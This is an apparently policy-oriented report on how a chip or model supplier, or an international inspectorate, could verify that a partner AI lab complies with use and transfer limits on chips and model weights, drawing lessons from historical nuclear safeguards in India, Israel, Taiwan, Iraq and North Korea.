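Where the agreement lets a partner run a model but not train one, inspectors could instead limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little data, but it couldn't easily join other groups for a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The method is a better fit for a partner that only provides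 a service than for the hypothetical lab, which has permission to fine-tune.

Chips could also keep signed records of their own work, which would give inspectors the clearest view, but only if the lab couldn't tamper with the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such security features from Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in the hardware itself after a chip leaves the factory.

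A separate secure processor attached to each chip might avoid this problem. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Progress since then seems limited. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in *How to Catch a GPU* that solutions for monitored sites had been proposed but not finalised. They were optimistic about these sites mainly because inspectors could have the power cut if all else failed.

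A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require an operator to switch off its chips if inspectors couldn't be confident about how it was using them. Inspectors would then confirm that the chips stayed off, which is easy to do. But a partner that has paid for 35,000 chips would be unlikely to agree to this requirement in an ordinary supply contract.

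For now, the supplier is also better placed to check use, at least for barred customers and the joint fine-tuning project. Its government has blacklists and intelligence on company ownership, and its engineers know the original model. If the supplier also runs the cloud service, it already has the logs.

The lab's independent research is harder to verify. To account for all its chips, the lab would have to show this work to a company that sells competing models, and it would probably withhold some of the details. Any job it withheld could be a violation, so its accounts would be weak evidence of compliance. An international inspector with no products to sell might persuade the lab to disclose everything, especially if the inspection took place in a neutral data centre. Until someone builds such a centre, neither the company nor an international inspector can verify this research with much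 confidence.

### Looking for other chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* claimed in 2025 that satellites could "easily" detect undeclared data centres. More recent work supports this only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten found that detection mostly works for sites with the power of at least 10,000 H100 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts, and is much harder for smaller sites.

Cooling equipment explains most of the difference. A 10-megawatt site fits into a fairly small building but needs large cooling towers or chillers, an unusual combination. A 1-megawatt site has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that searched satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their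 threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. If someone is, the two can't rule out secret sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The owner could put the chips underground, or inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity.

A second site running a copy of the hypothetical lab's weights could be far too small for satellites to find. One rack of 72 GB300 chips would draw about 170 kilowatts if it used as much power per chip as Humain's planned data centre. Electricity records wouldn't single it out either, because 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 100 kilowatts, according to an estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months, so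 it doesn't address a site this small.

Inspectors have a better chance of finding a hidden site through supply-chain records, because the site has to get its chips from somewhere. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the memory and machinery they require, so inspectors could record each new chip before it reaches a buyer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests holding the last registered owner responsible if a chip disappears.

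Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for more than 25 labs the size of the hypothetical one.

Trade records can also reveal smuggling after it has happened. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also mapped the ownership of a large chip importer that was already under US scrutiny. This shows that investigators can learn a lot without entering a data centre, but also that the restrictions did not stop these chips from reaching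 China.

A supplier can do this kind of work for its own products. If the lab bought its extra rack from a Chinese company, American sales records would not help, although US intelligence might. An international register could cover both suppliers' chips, but only if China joined it.

### People who know about a second site

A whistleblower might reveal a site that satellites and sales records miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so they can recognise a false one. Inspectors would also meet employees regularly in person, making it harder for the employer to cut off contact. Wasil and colleagues point to the US financial regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information.

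Such a programme could start quickly, and it would work best against large projects, which involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. But running a stolen copy of a model on a single rack might take only a handful of trusted people.

An employee of the partner lab who passes information to the American government could be prosecuted as a spy. Reporting to an international body that the employee's own government had joined might be safer, if the agreement protected whistleblowers.

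Inspectors who receive a tip need the right to act on it. Wasil and colleagues cite the short-notice "challenge" inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a state can request when it suspects a violation. At a suspected data centre, inspectors would look for chips, heavy power connections and cooling equipment. Even a day's notice might give the lab time to remove one rack, but a site with hundreds of racks would be harder to hide.

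An ordinary export licence gives the supplier no right to inspect undeclared sites. The supplier could negotiate access to other sites that the lab owns, but a partner government would probably be reluctant to open the rest of the country to American officials. An international inspector is therefore better placed to check undeclared sites, but only if the agreement gives it access to them.

Even with broad access, the international inspector would often need a national intelligence service to tell it where to look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations this way. The supplier's government may therefore be the first to suspect a second site, but only the international inspector has the right to enter it.

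## Whether model weights and research results can be checked once shared

A second site is useful to the hypothetical lab only if the lab has a model to run there. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so no inventory will show whether the lab has sent a copy.

Inspectors can still check custody, meaning where the lab keeps the weights, who has had access to them, and what data has left the lab. But a single gap in monitoring can undermine this evidence. If a camera fails at a uranium store, inspectors can measure the material again and trust the inventory from that day on. After even one night without monitoring a model, they can confirm that the original weights are still there but can no longer rule out a copy somewhere else.

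Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring a model's use requires inspectors to know about every copy, so it helps to have few places to watch. One approach they find promising is to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor it closely. The hypothetical agreement already names a single building. The supplier could also forbid backups of the first model elsewhere, since it has the original and can replace a lost copy.

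### Hosting and encryption

The supplier has the most control if it runs the machines. Its staff then manage the accounts and install the software, even when the building is in the partner's country, as with Microsoft's data centres in the Emirates. The partner's researchers can use the model but can't open the file containing its weights. The host government could still seize the building, so a cautious supplier would keep the encryption keys outside that country.

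The hypothetical lab runs its own machines, so the supplier would have to make the weights unreadable to the lab's administrators. Nvidia's chips have a feature for this called Confidential Computing, which creates a protected area (a "trusted execution environment") that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to see into. A supplier could use it as follows:

1. The supplier delivers the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key.
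2. A chip at the lab sends the supplier a signed report of its identity and the software it has loaded. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The supplier compares the report with a list of approved software and releases the key only if they match.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and passes out only the answers.

If the model weights were encrypted, anyone who stole a drive from the lab would have only scrambled data. The two sides could each hold half of the key to the jointly fine-tuned model, so that neither could decrypt it alone.

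The security flaws that make chips' records unreliable would weaken this method too. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, engineers still have to develop thoroughly vetted designs, and owners may have to replace insecure chips. The lab also keeps the chips in its building, so it can attack them for as long as it likes. Encryption on today's chips would probably stop a dishonest technician, but not a lab with its government's help.

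Encryption is also harder to use for research than for a service that answers questions, which can run the same approved software for months. Researchers rewrite their code every day, and the supplier would have to approve each version because a few added lines could write the weights to an ordinary disk. Inspectors might verify a machine's system software and still not know what code ran or where the model was. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists establishing these facts as an open problem when the owner is hiding them. The supplier could instead approve a fixed set of fine-tuning tools and let the lab choose the data and settings, but the lab would have to give up any experiment the tools didn't allow.

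### Access logs and security audits

A log can record which account opened the weights, when, and from which machine. The lab's computers can send each entry immediately to a machine the inspector controls, so that the lab can't edit the log later. But the lab's chips read all the weights every time they load the model, which may happen many times a day, so copying looks much like normal use unless the log also records where the data went. Logs are better at showing that too many people have access. If the agreement allows 20 engineers to open the weights and the log contains 60 accounts, the inspector has found a breach without having to prove that anyone copied them.

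In a security audit, specialists could place a dummy file the size of the model on the lab's network and try to steal it. This would be a good test of the defences against outsiders and individual employees, but the lab's managers could pass the audit honestly and still order a copy of the model afterwards.

The supplier can also mark the copy it hands over by slightly changing some of the weights in a pattern unique to that partner. If the model were later found abroad, the pattern could show whose copy it came from. However, further training might erase the mark, and the supplier would need the leaked weights to look for it.

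### How long it takes to send a model

Inspectors can also limit how fast data leaves the building. For a model with N parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at b bytes each and sent over a link that carries R bits a second, the transfer time in seconds is:

t = 8 × N × b / R

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring them takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

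A cap of 1 megabit would therefore give inspectors about three months to notice a steady leak. Nobody has to read the traffic to enforce it, so the lab could keep its messages encrypted. The cap also needs to apply only to outgoing data, so the lab could still bring in large datasets quickly. But the same cap gives much less protection to smaller files:

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
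|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, one byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Whole model, compressed to half a byte per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| Changes made by fine-tuning | 10 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 22 hours |
| A million long answers from the model | 4 gigabytes | 32 seconds | 9 hours |
| Training code | 100 megabytes | Under 1 second | 13 minutes |

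The sizes in the last three rows are illustrative assumptions. The fine-tuning row assumes the engineers used a common technique that stores the changes as a separate add-on, with 1% as many parameters as the model and the same one byte per parameter. Anyone who already had the original model could then receive the fine-tuned version in less than a day. The cap protects the supplier's original model much better than it protects the joint work.

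A cap of 1 megabit a second would suit a research team working inside the building, but not a large commercial service. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and take up about 4 bytes each. A 1-megabit link can therefore carry about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for some 600 people receiving answers at 50 tokens a second. If each of the lab's 35,000 chips produced 1,000 tokens a second, the answers alone would need a link of about 1.1 gigabits a second. Using only 1% of a 1-gigabit link, the lab could hide the weights in its normal traffic and send out the whole model in about nine days.

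The cap works only if data can't leave the lab any other way. Inspectors would have to find every cable and radio link, and the lab must not be able to adjust the device that enforces the cap. Even then, an employee could carry the model out by hand, because a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Guards could search people at the door, and the lab could block the ports on its servers and destroy broken drives on site instead of returning them for repair. These precautions would be normal at a military site but hard to keep up in a research lab with visitors, and they depend on guards who don't take orders from the lab's managers.

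### Consent to pass on research results

US nuclear agreements contain a standard term that requires the partner to get American consent before passing on what it has received, including nuclear material, reactors and classified nuclear information. The term is easiest to police for fuel, because a shipment is heavy, crosses a border and should appear in the accounts of both countries. The supplier would need another way to discover a transfer of research results.

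Fine-tuned models are the best candidates for a consent rule, since the agreement can easily define them. The supplier has a good chance of proving a breach if it obtains the suspect model's weights, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, and separately trained models would not match so closely. If the new owner offers the model only over the internet, investigators would have to compare its answers with the original's, which is much weaker evidence. The consent rule should also cover publication, since once the developers have released a model openly, as they did with Jais 2, nobody else needs to ask permission. Each side could have a right of consent over the jointly fine-tuned model, so that the supplier couldn't freely pass on the lab's work either.

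Consent is much harder to apply to models trained on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. A developer collects many answers from one model and trains another on them. The new model can have entirely different weights, so comparing the two models' weights would not reveal where the new one learned its skills. It is also unclear how many answers should trigger the rule. Applying it after a single answer would be too broad, because people post AI-written text online and other developers train on it. A more workable rule would require consent for deliberately collecting more than, say, 100,000 answers. A supplier that hosts the model could notice this in its logs, but the hypothetical lab could generate the answers unseen on its own copy and send a million of them abroad overnight, even with the cap in place.

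Code is easy to name in a consent clause, and a word-for-word copy is easy to recognise. But an AI coding tool can quickly rewrite a program so that it looks different but does the same thing. The clause would mainly deter companies that fear a lawsuit.

Retransfer consent is not practical for what staff have learned. An engineer who knows which experiments failed at the joint lab will avoid them in the next job without taking any files. The supplier could demand secrecy agreements, or a waiting period before staff join a listed competitor, but the partner country's courts would have to enforce them, and inspectors cannot check what someone remembers. US export law applies at the point of disclosure, treating the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even within the United States. A joint lab could similarly decide in advance who may see which experiments. This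 would protect the most sensitive methods, but it might exclude the people whose skills were the reason for working together.

### The law on transferring weights

The United States had an export control specifically for model weights for less than two years. The Bureau of Industry and Security created it in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, to cover certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers have not published the weights. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control exempted models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and all open-weight models. Another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says closed models less powerful than the best open ones were exempt as well. The rule also set security conditions for storing the most advanced American models abroad.

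The rule could apply to weights produced in another country if the developer used advanced chips made with US technology, so a jointly fine-tuned model might have come under US law regardless of the contract's terms. The rule also warned American cloud companies about a possible way around the control in which, according to Faegre Drinker, a foreign group's American subsidiary has an advanced model trained in a US data centre and then asks for the weights.

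The Bureau of Industry and Security says it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, but the rule remained in the regulations after the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule and that the department had to submit it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury wrote at the time that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that companies had to decide how much risk to take. The November 2026 rule settled the matter by removing the control on weights and, as Holland & Knight note, the provision on weights produced abroad.

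As of December 2026, the US control list has no specific entry for advanced model weights. A supplier still has to observe the general controls on forbidden uses and users, such as foreign military intelligence. The November rule can also affect models indirectly, because under a passage quoted by Holland & Knight, a data centre may need a licence for its chips if one of its customers trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The written assurance on re-exports in the UAE's licence exception doesn't make up for the missing entry, because a supplier needs an exception only for goods that would otherwise require a licence.

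BIS can also require a licence by writing to a particular company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including foreign employees in the United States. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon had found what the government considered a way around Fable's safeguards.

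Mayer Brown considers the legal basis new in two ways. The department treated the models themselves as controlled technology, whereas it had previously controlled only weights or source code. It also treated online access as a release of that technology, although three BIS opinions between 2009 and 2014 had said that using software remotely, without receiving it, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the department withdrew it on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The withdrawal doesn't settle whether BIS could use the same argument again.

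For an ordinary transfer to a friendly country, the supplier has to rely mainly on the contract. It can limit where the lab keeps the weights, extend the same conditions to fine-tuned models, give auditors access and require deletion when the project ends. But the lab can't prove deletion, for the same reason that an inventory can't reveal a copy, so even a signed certificate would be only an assurance. A contract also binds only those who sign it. If the lab passed the weights to another company, the supplier could sue the lab, but it would have to rely on trade-secret law to pursue the other company, possibly in a country whose courts have little interest in helping.

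### Access without a copy

A supplier can avoid most of these problems by keeping the weights and letting the partner use the model over the internet, as OpenAI appears to do with ChatGPT for the UAE government. The partner sends questions or training data, and the supplier's machines answer the questions or fine-tune the model on the data.

Having only online access to a model limits joint research more than ordinary use, because scientists studying how the model reaches an answer have to examine the numbers inside it as it runs, and an ordinary online connection doesn't show them. The supplier could let visiting researchers do this on its machines and take home only approved results. But the supplier would see their failed experiments and any data they uploaded, which for a government project might include confidential records. If the supplier later retired the model, the partner could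 no longer repeat its experiments.

The partner also comes to depend on decisions made in another country. When the Commerce Department's letter arrived in June, Anthropic said that it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It began restoring general access on July 1, nearly three weeks later. A foreign lab relying on either model would have lost access even if it had kept all its promises, while a lab with its own copy could at least have kept the model running.

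A supplier that keeps the weights at home may still be subject to export law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its rules. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over such services. Congress has not passed the bill, but BIS issued the November rule anyway.

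A contract could reduce the dependence by requiring several months' notice before the supplier withdraws a model. The two sides could also leave an encrypted copy with a neutral third party, which would release it if the supplier cut off access for any reason other than a breach. But an American order might also bind that third party if the weights still counted as American technology. A partner that worries most about being cut off may do better with an open model such as K2 Horizon, which nobody can take back, even if a closed model would be more capable.

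A mix of hosted access and shared weights would probably have been the sensible arrangement for the hypothetical lab. The supplier could have hosted the frontier model and fine-tuned it with the lab's data, and handed over an older or smaller model for experiments that need the weights. The lab would have lost some research on the newest model. In return, the supplier could have offered it easier inspections, since a leak of those weights would do much less damage.

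### Whether the inspector's nationality matters

An inspector of any nationality who arrives after someone has taken a copy of the model weights may find no trace of it, so safeguards depend mainly on preventing copying. The supplier is best placed to do this because it decides what to hand over and can hold the keys and host the model. It also has a strong reason to do it well, since the weights are its own property. An international inspectorate would add little to the supplier's defences against a leak.

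Nationality matters more for equipment inside the partner's building. The lab might not want the supplier's device on its outgoing line, in case the supplier used it to read the lab's traffic or cut off its connection. It might accept a device from a neutral body, especially one that only counted bits and that both sides could take apart before installation. Similarly, the lab might object to the supplier's guards searching staff at the door but accept guards from a neutral body.

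An outsider would also be useful after a suspected leak. Identifying a copy requires comparing it with the original, and if the supplier did this alone, the partner and other countries would have only its word for the result. Neutral experts could compare the models in a closed room and publish only whether they matched. Their finding would be more credible than the supplier's, but it would not help recover the copy.

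Neither kind of inspector can do much about what the lab's staff have learned, or about a model trained on answers the lab generated privately. The supplier can limit both only by deciding what to share before the work begins. Once the hypothetical supplier had delivered the first model's weights, the choice of inspector could affect how quickly someone noticed a leak and who believed the finding, but would have much less effect on whether the lab could copy them.

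## What national and international nuclear inspectors found and missed

Nobody has inspected AI labs for long enough to show whether national or international inspectors do better. Nuclear inspectors have worked for supplier countries and for international bodies since the 1950s. Their record shows how each kind can fail, but not how often each succeeds, because the best-documented cases are mostly those in which something went wrong.

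### From American inspectors to the IAEA

American safeguards began as a bilateral system. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme for sharing civil nuclear technology under controls. Scheinman (2005), in *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies*, counts more than twenty US cooperation agreements by the time the IAEA opened in 1957. All but one gave the United States inspection rights, which it could later transfer to an international agency.

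The exception was the agreement with Euratom. The US government wanted to support European integration, so it let the new community inspect American material in its own member states. Supporters of the IAEA disliked this because other countries could ask for the same treatment.

Few suppliers other than the United States wanted to inspect their customers. According to *Norway's Nuclear Odyssey* (Forland, 1997), only the United States had developed methods for checking nuclear work in a customer's country. Smaller suppliers tended to support the IAEA partly because it would carry out inspections for them. But India and the Soviet Union saw no urgency. The agency wrote its first inspection rules only after Japan asked in 1959 for help getting fuel for a research reactor, and it adopted them in 1961.

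The Kennedy administration then spent two years debating how to get its partners, many of whom had misgivings about the IAEA, to accept the agency's inspectors in place of American ones. Some officials favoured more coercive methods, but the administration decided to rely on persuasion as a general rule. It still had some leverage when agreements expired. Willrich (1966), in *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace*, notes that Brazil and Turkey accepted future IAEA inspection when they received short extensions.

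The transfers began in 1962, and by June 1965 the United States had signed transfer agreements with 13 countries. It also opened several of its own reactors to the IAEA, at first to give the agency what the agreement called a "field laboratory". By then, the IAEA's board had authorised only 14 inspectors.

The transfer changed who inspected but gave the inspectors little more to see. They still checked particular plants and materials, and Scheinman points out that a state could build other plants without telling anyone. Similarly, if a supplier of AI chips handed its inspection rights at one data centre to an international body, a state could still build undisclosed ones elsewhere.

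### Canada's reactor in India

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as development aid. India agreed to use the reactor for peaceful purposes only (NonPro Archive, *CIRUS Reactor*, 1956), but Canada had no right to inspect it.

Canada obtained a few rights in February 1960, in a letter that both governments kept secret. A Canadian diplomat showed it to American officials, whose notes are in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). India's atomic energy commission would inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year. Canada could request a joint audit, but the two countries would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although, according to the letter, nobody could tell it from plutonium made with Indian fuel in the same reactor.

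One of the Americans replied that the letter meant "the Canadians had no safeguards". The diplomat privately agreed that the terms were bad, but said that Canada was already too committed to the project when safeguards came up, and that India would otherwise have finished the reactor with its own fuel. Canada feared that the reactor would then fail and embarrass it. A supplier that leaves inspection until after delivery can expect to have to defend similarly weak terms.

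Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, which draws on declassified American files, reports that even with these weak rights, Canadian inspectors found cause for alarm when they visited the reactor in 1968. The operators had irradiated some of the fuel only lightly, which yields plutonium suitable for weapons. The Canadians thought India could make up to 12 kilograms a year, one and a half times the amount the IAEA now uses as its threshold for a bomb.

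The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor and also had India's promise of peaceful use. In 1970 it told India that using the plutonium in explosives would break that promise. India replied that it could use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, which its officials said included explosives for civil engineering. According to a US cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), Canada's own nuclear regulator thought by 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap.

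India tested a device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) confirms that the plutonium came from CIRUS. The inspectors had found the warning sign six years earlier, but Canada could not prove a breach because there was no agreed definition of "peaceful." The hypothetical lab could exploit a ban on "weapons research" in the same way, by describing a model that finds flaws in foreign computer networks as defensive. The supplier could know exactly what the model did and still be unable to show that the agreement forbade it.

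Canada's next project with India, on power reactors, had better safeguards. IAEA safeguards took effect there in September 1971 under the agreement published as *INFCIRC/211*, but they did not cover CIRUS.

### Norway's heavy water in Israel

Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, so a country can make plutonium without enriching uranium. Israel asked Norway and the United States for heavy water in 1956. The Americans insisted on safeguards. Norway's exporting company, Noratom, was eager to sell, but the Norwegian foreign ministry also wanted safeguards, and the talks lasted until 1959.

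In the compromise Forland describes, Israel promised to use the 20 tons of heavy water only for peaceful purposes and gave Norway the right to verify this. But Norwegian inspectors could check only that the water existed outside the reactor, and had no right to follow it inside. Norway informed the United States in confidence. According to the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Memorandum of Conversation with Norwegian Foreign Ministry* (1959), Norway could cancel the deal if Israel broke the terms, and the two countries could agree to hand inspection to the IAEA later.

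Norway last inspected Israel's heavy water in 1961, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported. Israel used the water to start its reactor at Dimona two years later, so Norway checked it only before it could have been used to produce plutonium.

The agreement stayed secret until 1986, when the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American campaign group, publicised Norway's rights. Its *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water* gives the group's own account of what followed. In 1987 Norway asked Israel to admit the IAEA. Israel refused, arguing that the agency was biased and that nobody could distinguish the Norwegian water from other stocks. A Norwegian technical team went to Israel that October, but Israel didn't let it inspect.

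In 1988 Israel offered to show Norwegian officials about nine tons of heavy water, away from Dimona and without access to any plutonium. Opposition in Norway's parliament blocked the plan. In 1990 Israel agreed to sell 10.5 tons back, saying the rest had been lost during operation, a claim the Wisconsin Project disputes. The Jerusalem Post's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway* reports that the purchase in 1991 ended Norway's right to inspect. Norway never learned from an inspection what Israel had made with the water.

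The United States sold Israel four tons of heavy water in 1963. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Norway's Heavy Water Scandals*, Israel put this water under international inspection and says it never used it. Israel could leave the American water in storage because it had Norwegian water, so this case doesn't show that stricter terms worked. France similarly ran its civilian reactors on inspected American water and used Norwegian water to make material for bombs.

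A partner lab could divide its work in the same way, using inspected American chips for everything the agreement permits and another supplier's chips for work it doesn't permit. The American inspectors would then correctly report that the American chips were used in full compliance, but their report would not cover the other chips.

### American visits to Dimona

The United States also inspected Dimona, with much better access than Norway had. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes eight visits between 1961 and 1969, seven of them after President Kennedy forced Israel to accept regular visits in 1963. Israel said the reactor was for research and training.

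Israel hid a six-storey underground plant at the Dimona site for separating plutonium from used fuel. Israeli staff spent weeks preparing for each visit, disguising parts of the site and rehearsing a consistent story about training scientists for a future nuclear power industry. Workers finished the underground plant by 1965 and began producing weapons-grade plutonium in 1966.

The American scientists who inspected Israel's Dimona reactor searched for a separation plant, radioactive waste and signs that operators were changing the fuel too often. In 1965 they reported "no near term possibility of a weapons development program", but recommended a visit at least once a year. In 1966 they acknowledged a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since January 1965, and asked US intelligence to watch the whole country for a hidden plant. In April 1967, a few weeks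 before Israel assembled its first nuclear devices, they stated without qualification that Dimona had no separation plant.

Yearly visits were also too far apart. Israel was processing the reactor's fuel every six months, so it could complete a cycle between visits.

National inspectors should have had an advantage in intelligence, since they worked for the same government as the CIA. In December 1960, before the first visit, an American intelligence committee had written that the project included a plutonium separation plant. Later estimates dropped the claim for reasons that Cohen and Burr can't explain. The National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020) reports that Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told American diplomats in January 1965 that he was nearly certain Israel had begun a weapons project. In March 1967 a State Department report relayed a claim from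 sources in Tel Aviv that the plant was at Dimona and finished or nearly finished. Historians don't know whether the team that visited the following month had seen the report.

Inspectors can miss violations even at covered sites. The forbidden plant at Dimona was inside the fence of the only place the inspectors visited, but they missed it because their hosts decided what they saw. At the hypothetical lab, 100 racks would be difficult to hide this way because of the power and cooling they need, but a single rack in a storeroom would be easy to hide if the lab's staff led the tour.

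### American pressure on Taiwan

The United States was more successful in Taiwan, which bought a Canadian research reactor similar to CIRUS. The reactor started up in 1973. IAEA inspectors had access to it, even though Taiwan had lost its membership when Beijing took over China's seat. But American officials suspected that Taiwan wanted to separate plutonium.

In 1976 Taiwan promised the United States that it would not separate plutonium. The following year American officials made it shut down its research reactor temporarily and dismantle equipment for separating plutonium. Taiwan later revived parts of the programme. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the institute that ran the reactor and an informant for the CIA, left for the United States. American officials used what they knew to make Taiwan close the reactor permanently.

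This is the strongest historical case for supplier control. A second promise would probably have achieved little without an informant inside the institute, and the informant would have achieved little if Taiwan had not depended on the United States for reactor fuel and protection against China. Few AI partners will depend on their supplier as heavily, although a lab that needs American chips every year or two would be partly dependent in the same way.

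### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material. The inspectors visited declared plants and checked the material there, normally at measuring points agreed in advance. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had also run a secret weapons programme, which employed thousands of people and cost about a billion dollars. Some of it was close to the buildings they had been visiting. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded that detecting misuse of declared material was probably not the most important part of the problem.

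States limited the inspectors' access deliberately. The IAEA's founding statute provides for access "at all times to all places", but only where a specific agreement allows it. When states negotiated the treaty's inspection system around 1970, advanced industrial countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspectors would expose commercial secrets and put their companies at a disadvantage to American and British ones. They obtained limits on how often inspectors could come and where they could go. AI companies and their governments have the same fears today and would probably ask for the same limits.

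According to Scheinman, the system's designers assumed that foreign intelligence would find secret plants, that open societies couldn't keep them hidden for long, or that hidden work would eventually cause discrepancies in the declared accounts. Iraq largely avoided such discrepancies by building a separate programme. American planners in the 1940s had already judged inspection of national programmes too weak and had proposed international ownership instead. Ozga (2001) argues in *The Principles of Nuclear Control* that governments then weakened the system in the ways those planners had predicted, because they wanted one that many states would accept.

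In North Korea the inspectors did much better. The country declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium only once. IAEA inspectors took samples from the equipment and the waste, and laboratory analysis pointed to several separations over a longer period, which meant the declaration was false. OTA notes that the United States almost certainly could not have visited the plants where the IAEA took these samples.

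American intelligence then supplied satellite images of two places that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both, and North Korea refused. The agency couldn't force its way in, so its board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council.

The case against North Korea combined an international body's access with a national government's pictures, and neither party could have made it as well alone. The hypothetical lab's second site would require a similar partnership. But the inspectors caught North Korea through evidence of work done before they arrived, which a data centre might not contain.

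### How the two cases led to the Additional Protocol

Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, concluded from the agency's experience in Iraq that it needed more information, more physical access and better access to the Security Council. The Council responded in January 1992 by declaring that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatened international peace and that it would act on violations the IAEA reported. The agency's board confirmed that inspectors could request special inspections at places a state had not declared. The board added that inspectors could base these requests on intelligence from member states, as they did a year later in North Korea.

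In 1993 the agency's staff began working out a broader set of reforms, called "93+2" because they hoped to finish in time for a treaty conference in 1995. In June 1995 the board approved the measures that existing agreements allowed. Inspectors could now take environmental samples wherever they already had access, make more unannounced visits, leave monitoring equipment running and ask about plants that had closed. The remaining measures required a new legal text, which became the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997.

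The protocol is based on the idea that each part of a nuclear programme is evidence of the others. A state that enriches uranium needs ore, special equipment, trained staff and buildings, and the work leaves traces nearby. The agency therefore mapped every known technical route to weapons material, listing the equipment, skills and traces that each involves. Analysts compare this map with the wider declarations that states make under the protocol and look for inconsistencies that inspectors can investigate, such as imports of equipment that none of a state's declared plants could use.

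The protocol also made it easier to ask for access. Special inspections were so rare that requesting one amounted to an accusation. "Complementary access" under the protocol is closer to routine inspection, and a state can grant it without appearing to be under suspicion. Governments could previously stall by delaying acceptance of a new inspector or issuing a fresh visa for each trip. Under the protocol, an inspector is accepted unless the state objects within three months, and the state must then issue a multiple-entry visa within a month.

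Joining the protocol is voluntary, so it spread slowly. In November 2004, thirteen years after the discovery in Iraq, it was in force in 61 states. Scheinman adds that no inspectorate can be certain that a state has declared everything, and that a complete declaration becomes incomplete if the state later starts a secret programme.

### Inspectors from the same region

Euratom shows that an international inspectorate can be regional. Governments negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty refused to let Euratom's inspections entirely replace the IAEA's. Instead, the two bodies inspect the most sensitive plants jointly, and Euratom sometimes does routine inspections elsewhere in place of the IAEA. Each reaches its own conclusions, so outsiders who distrust Europeans inspecting one another can look to the IAEA's.

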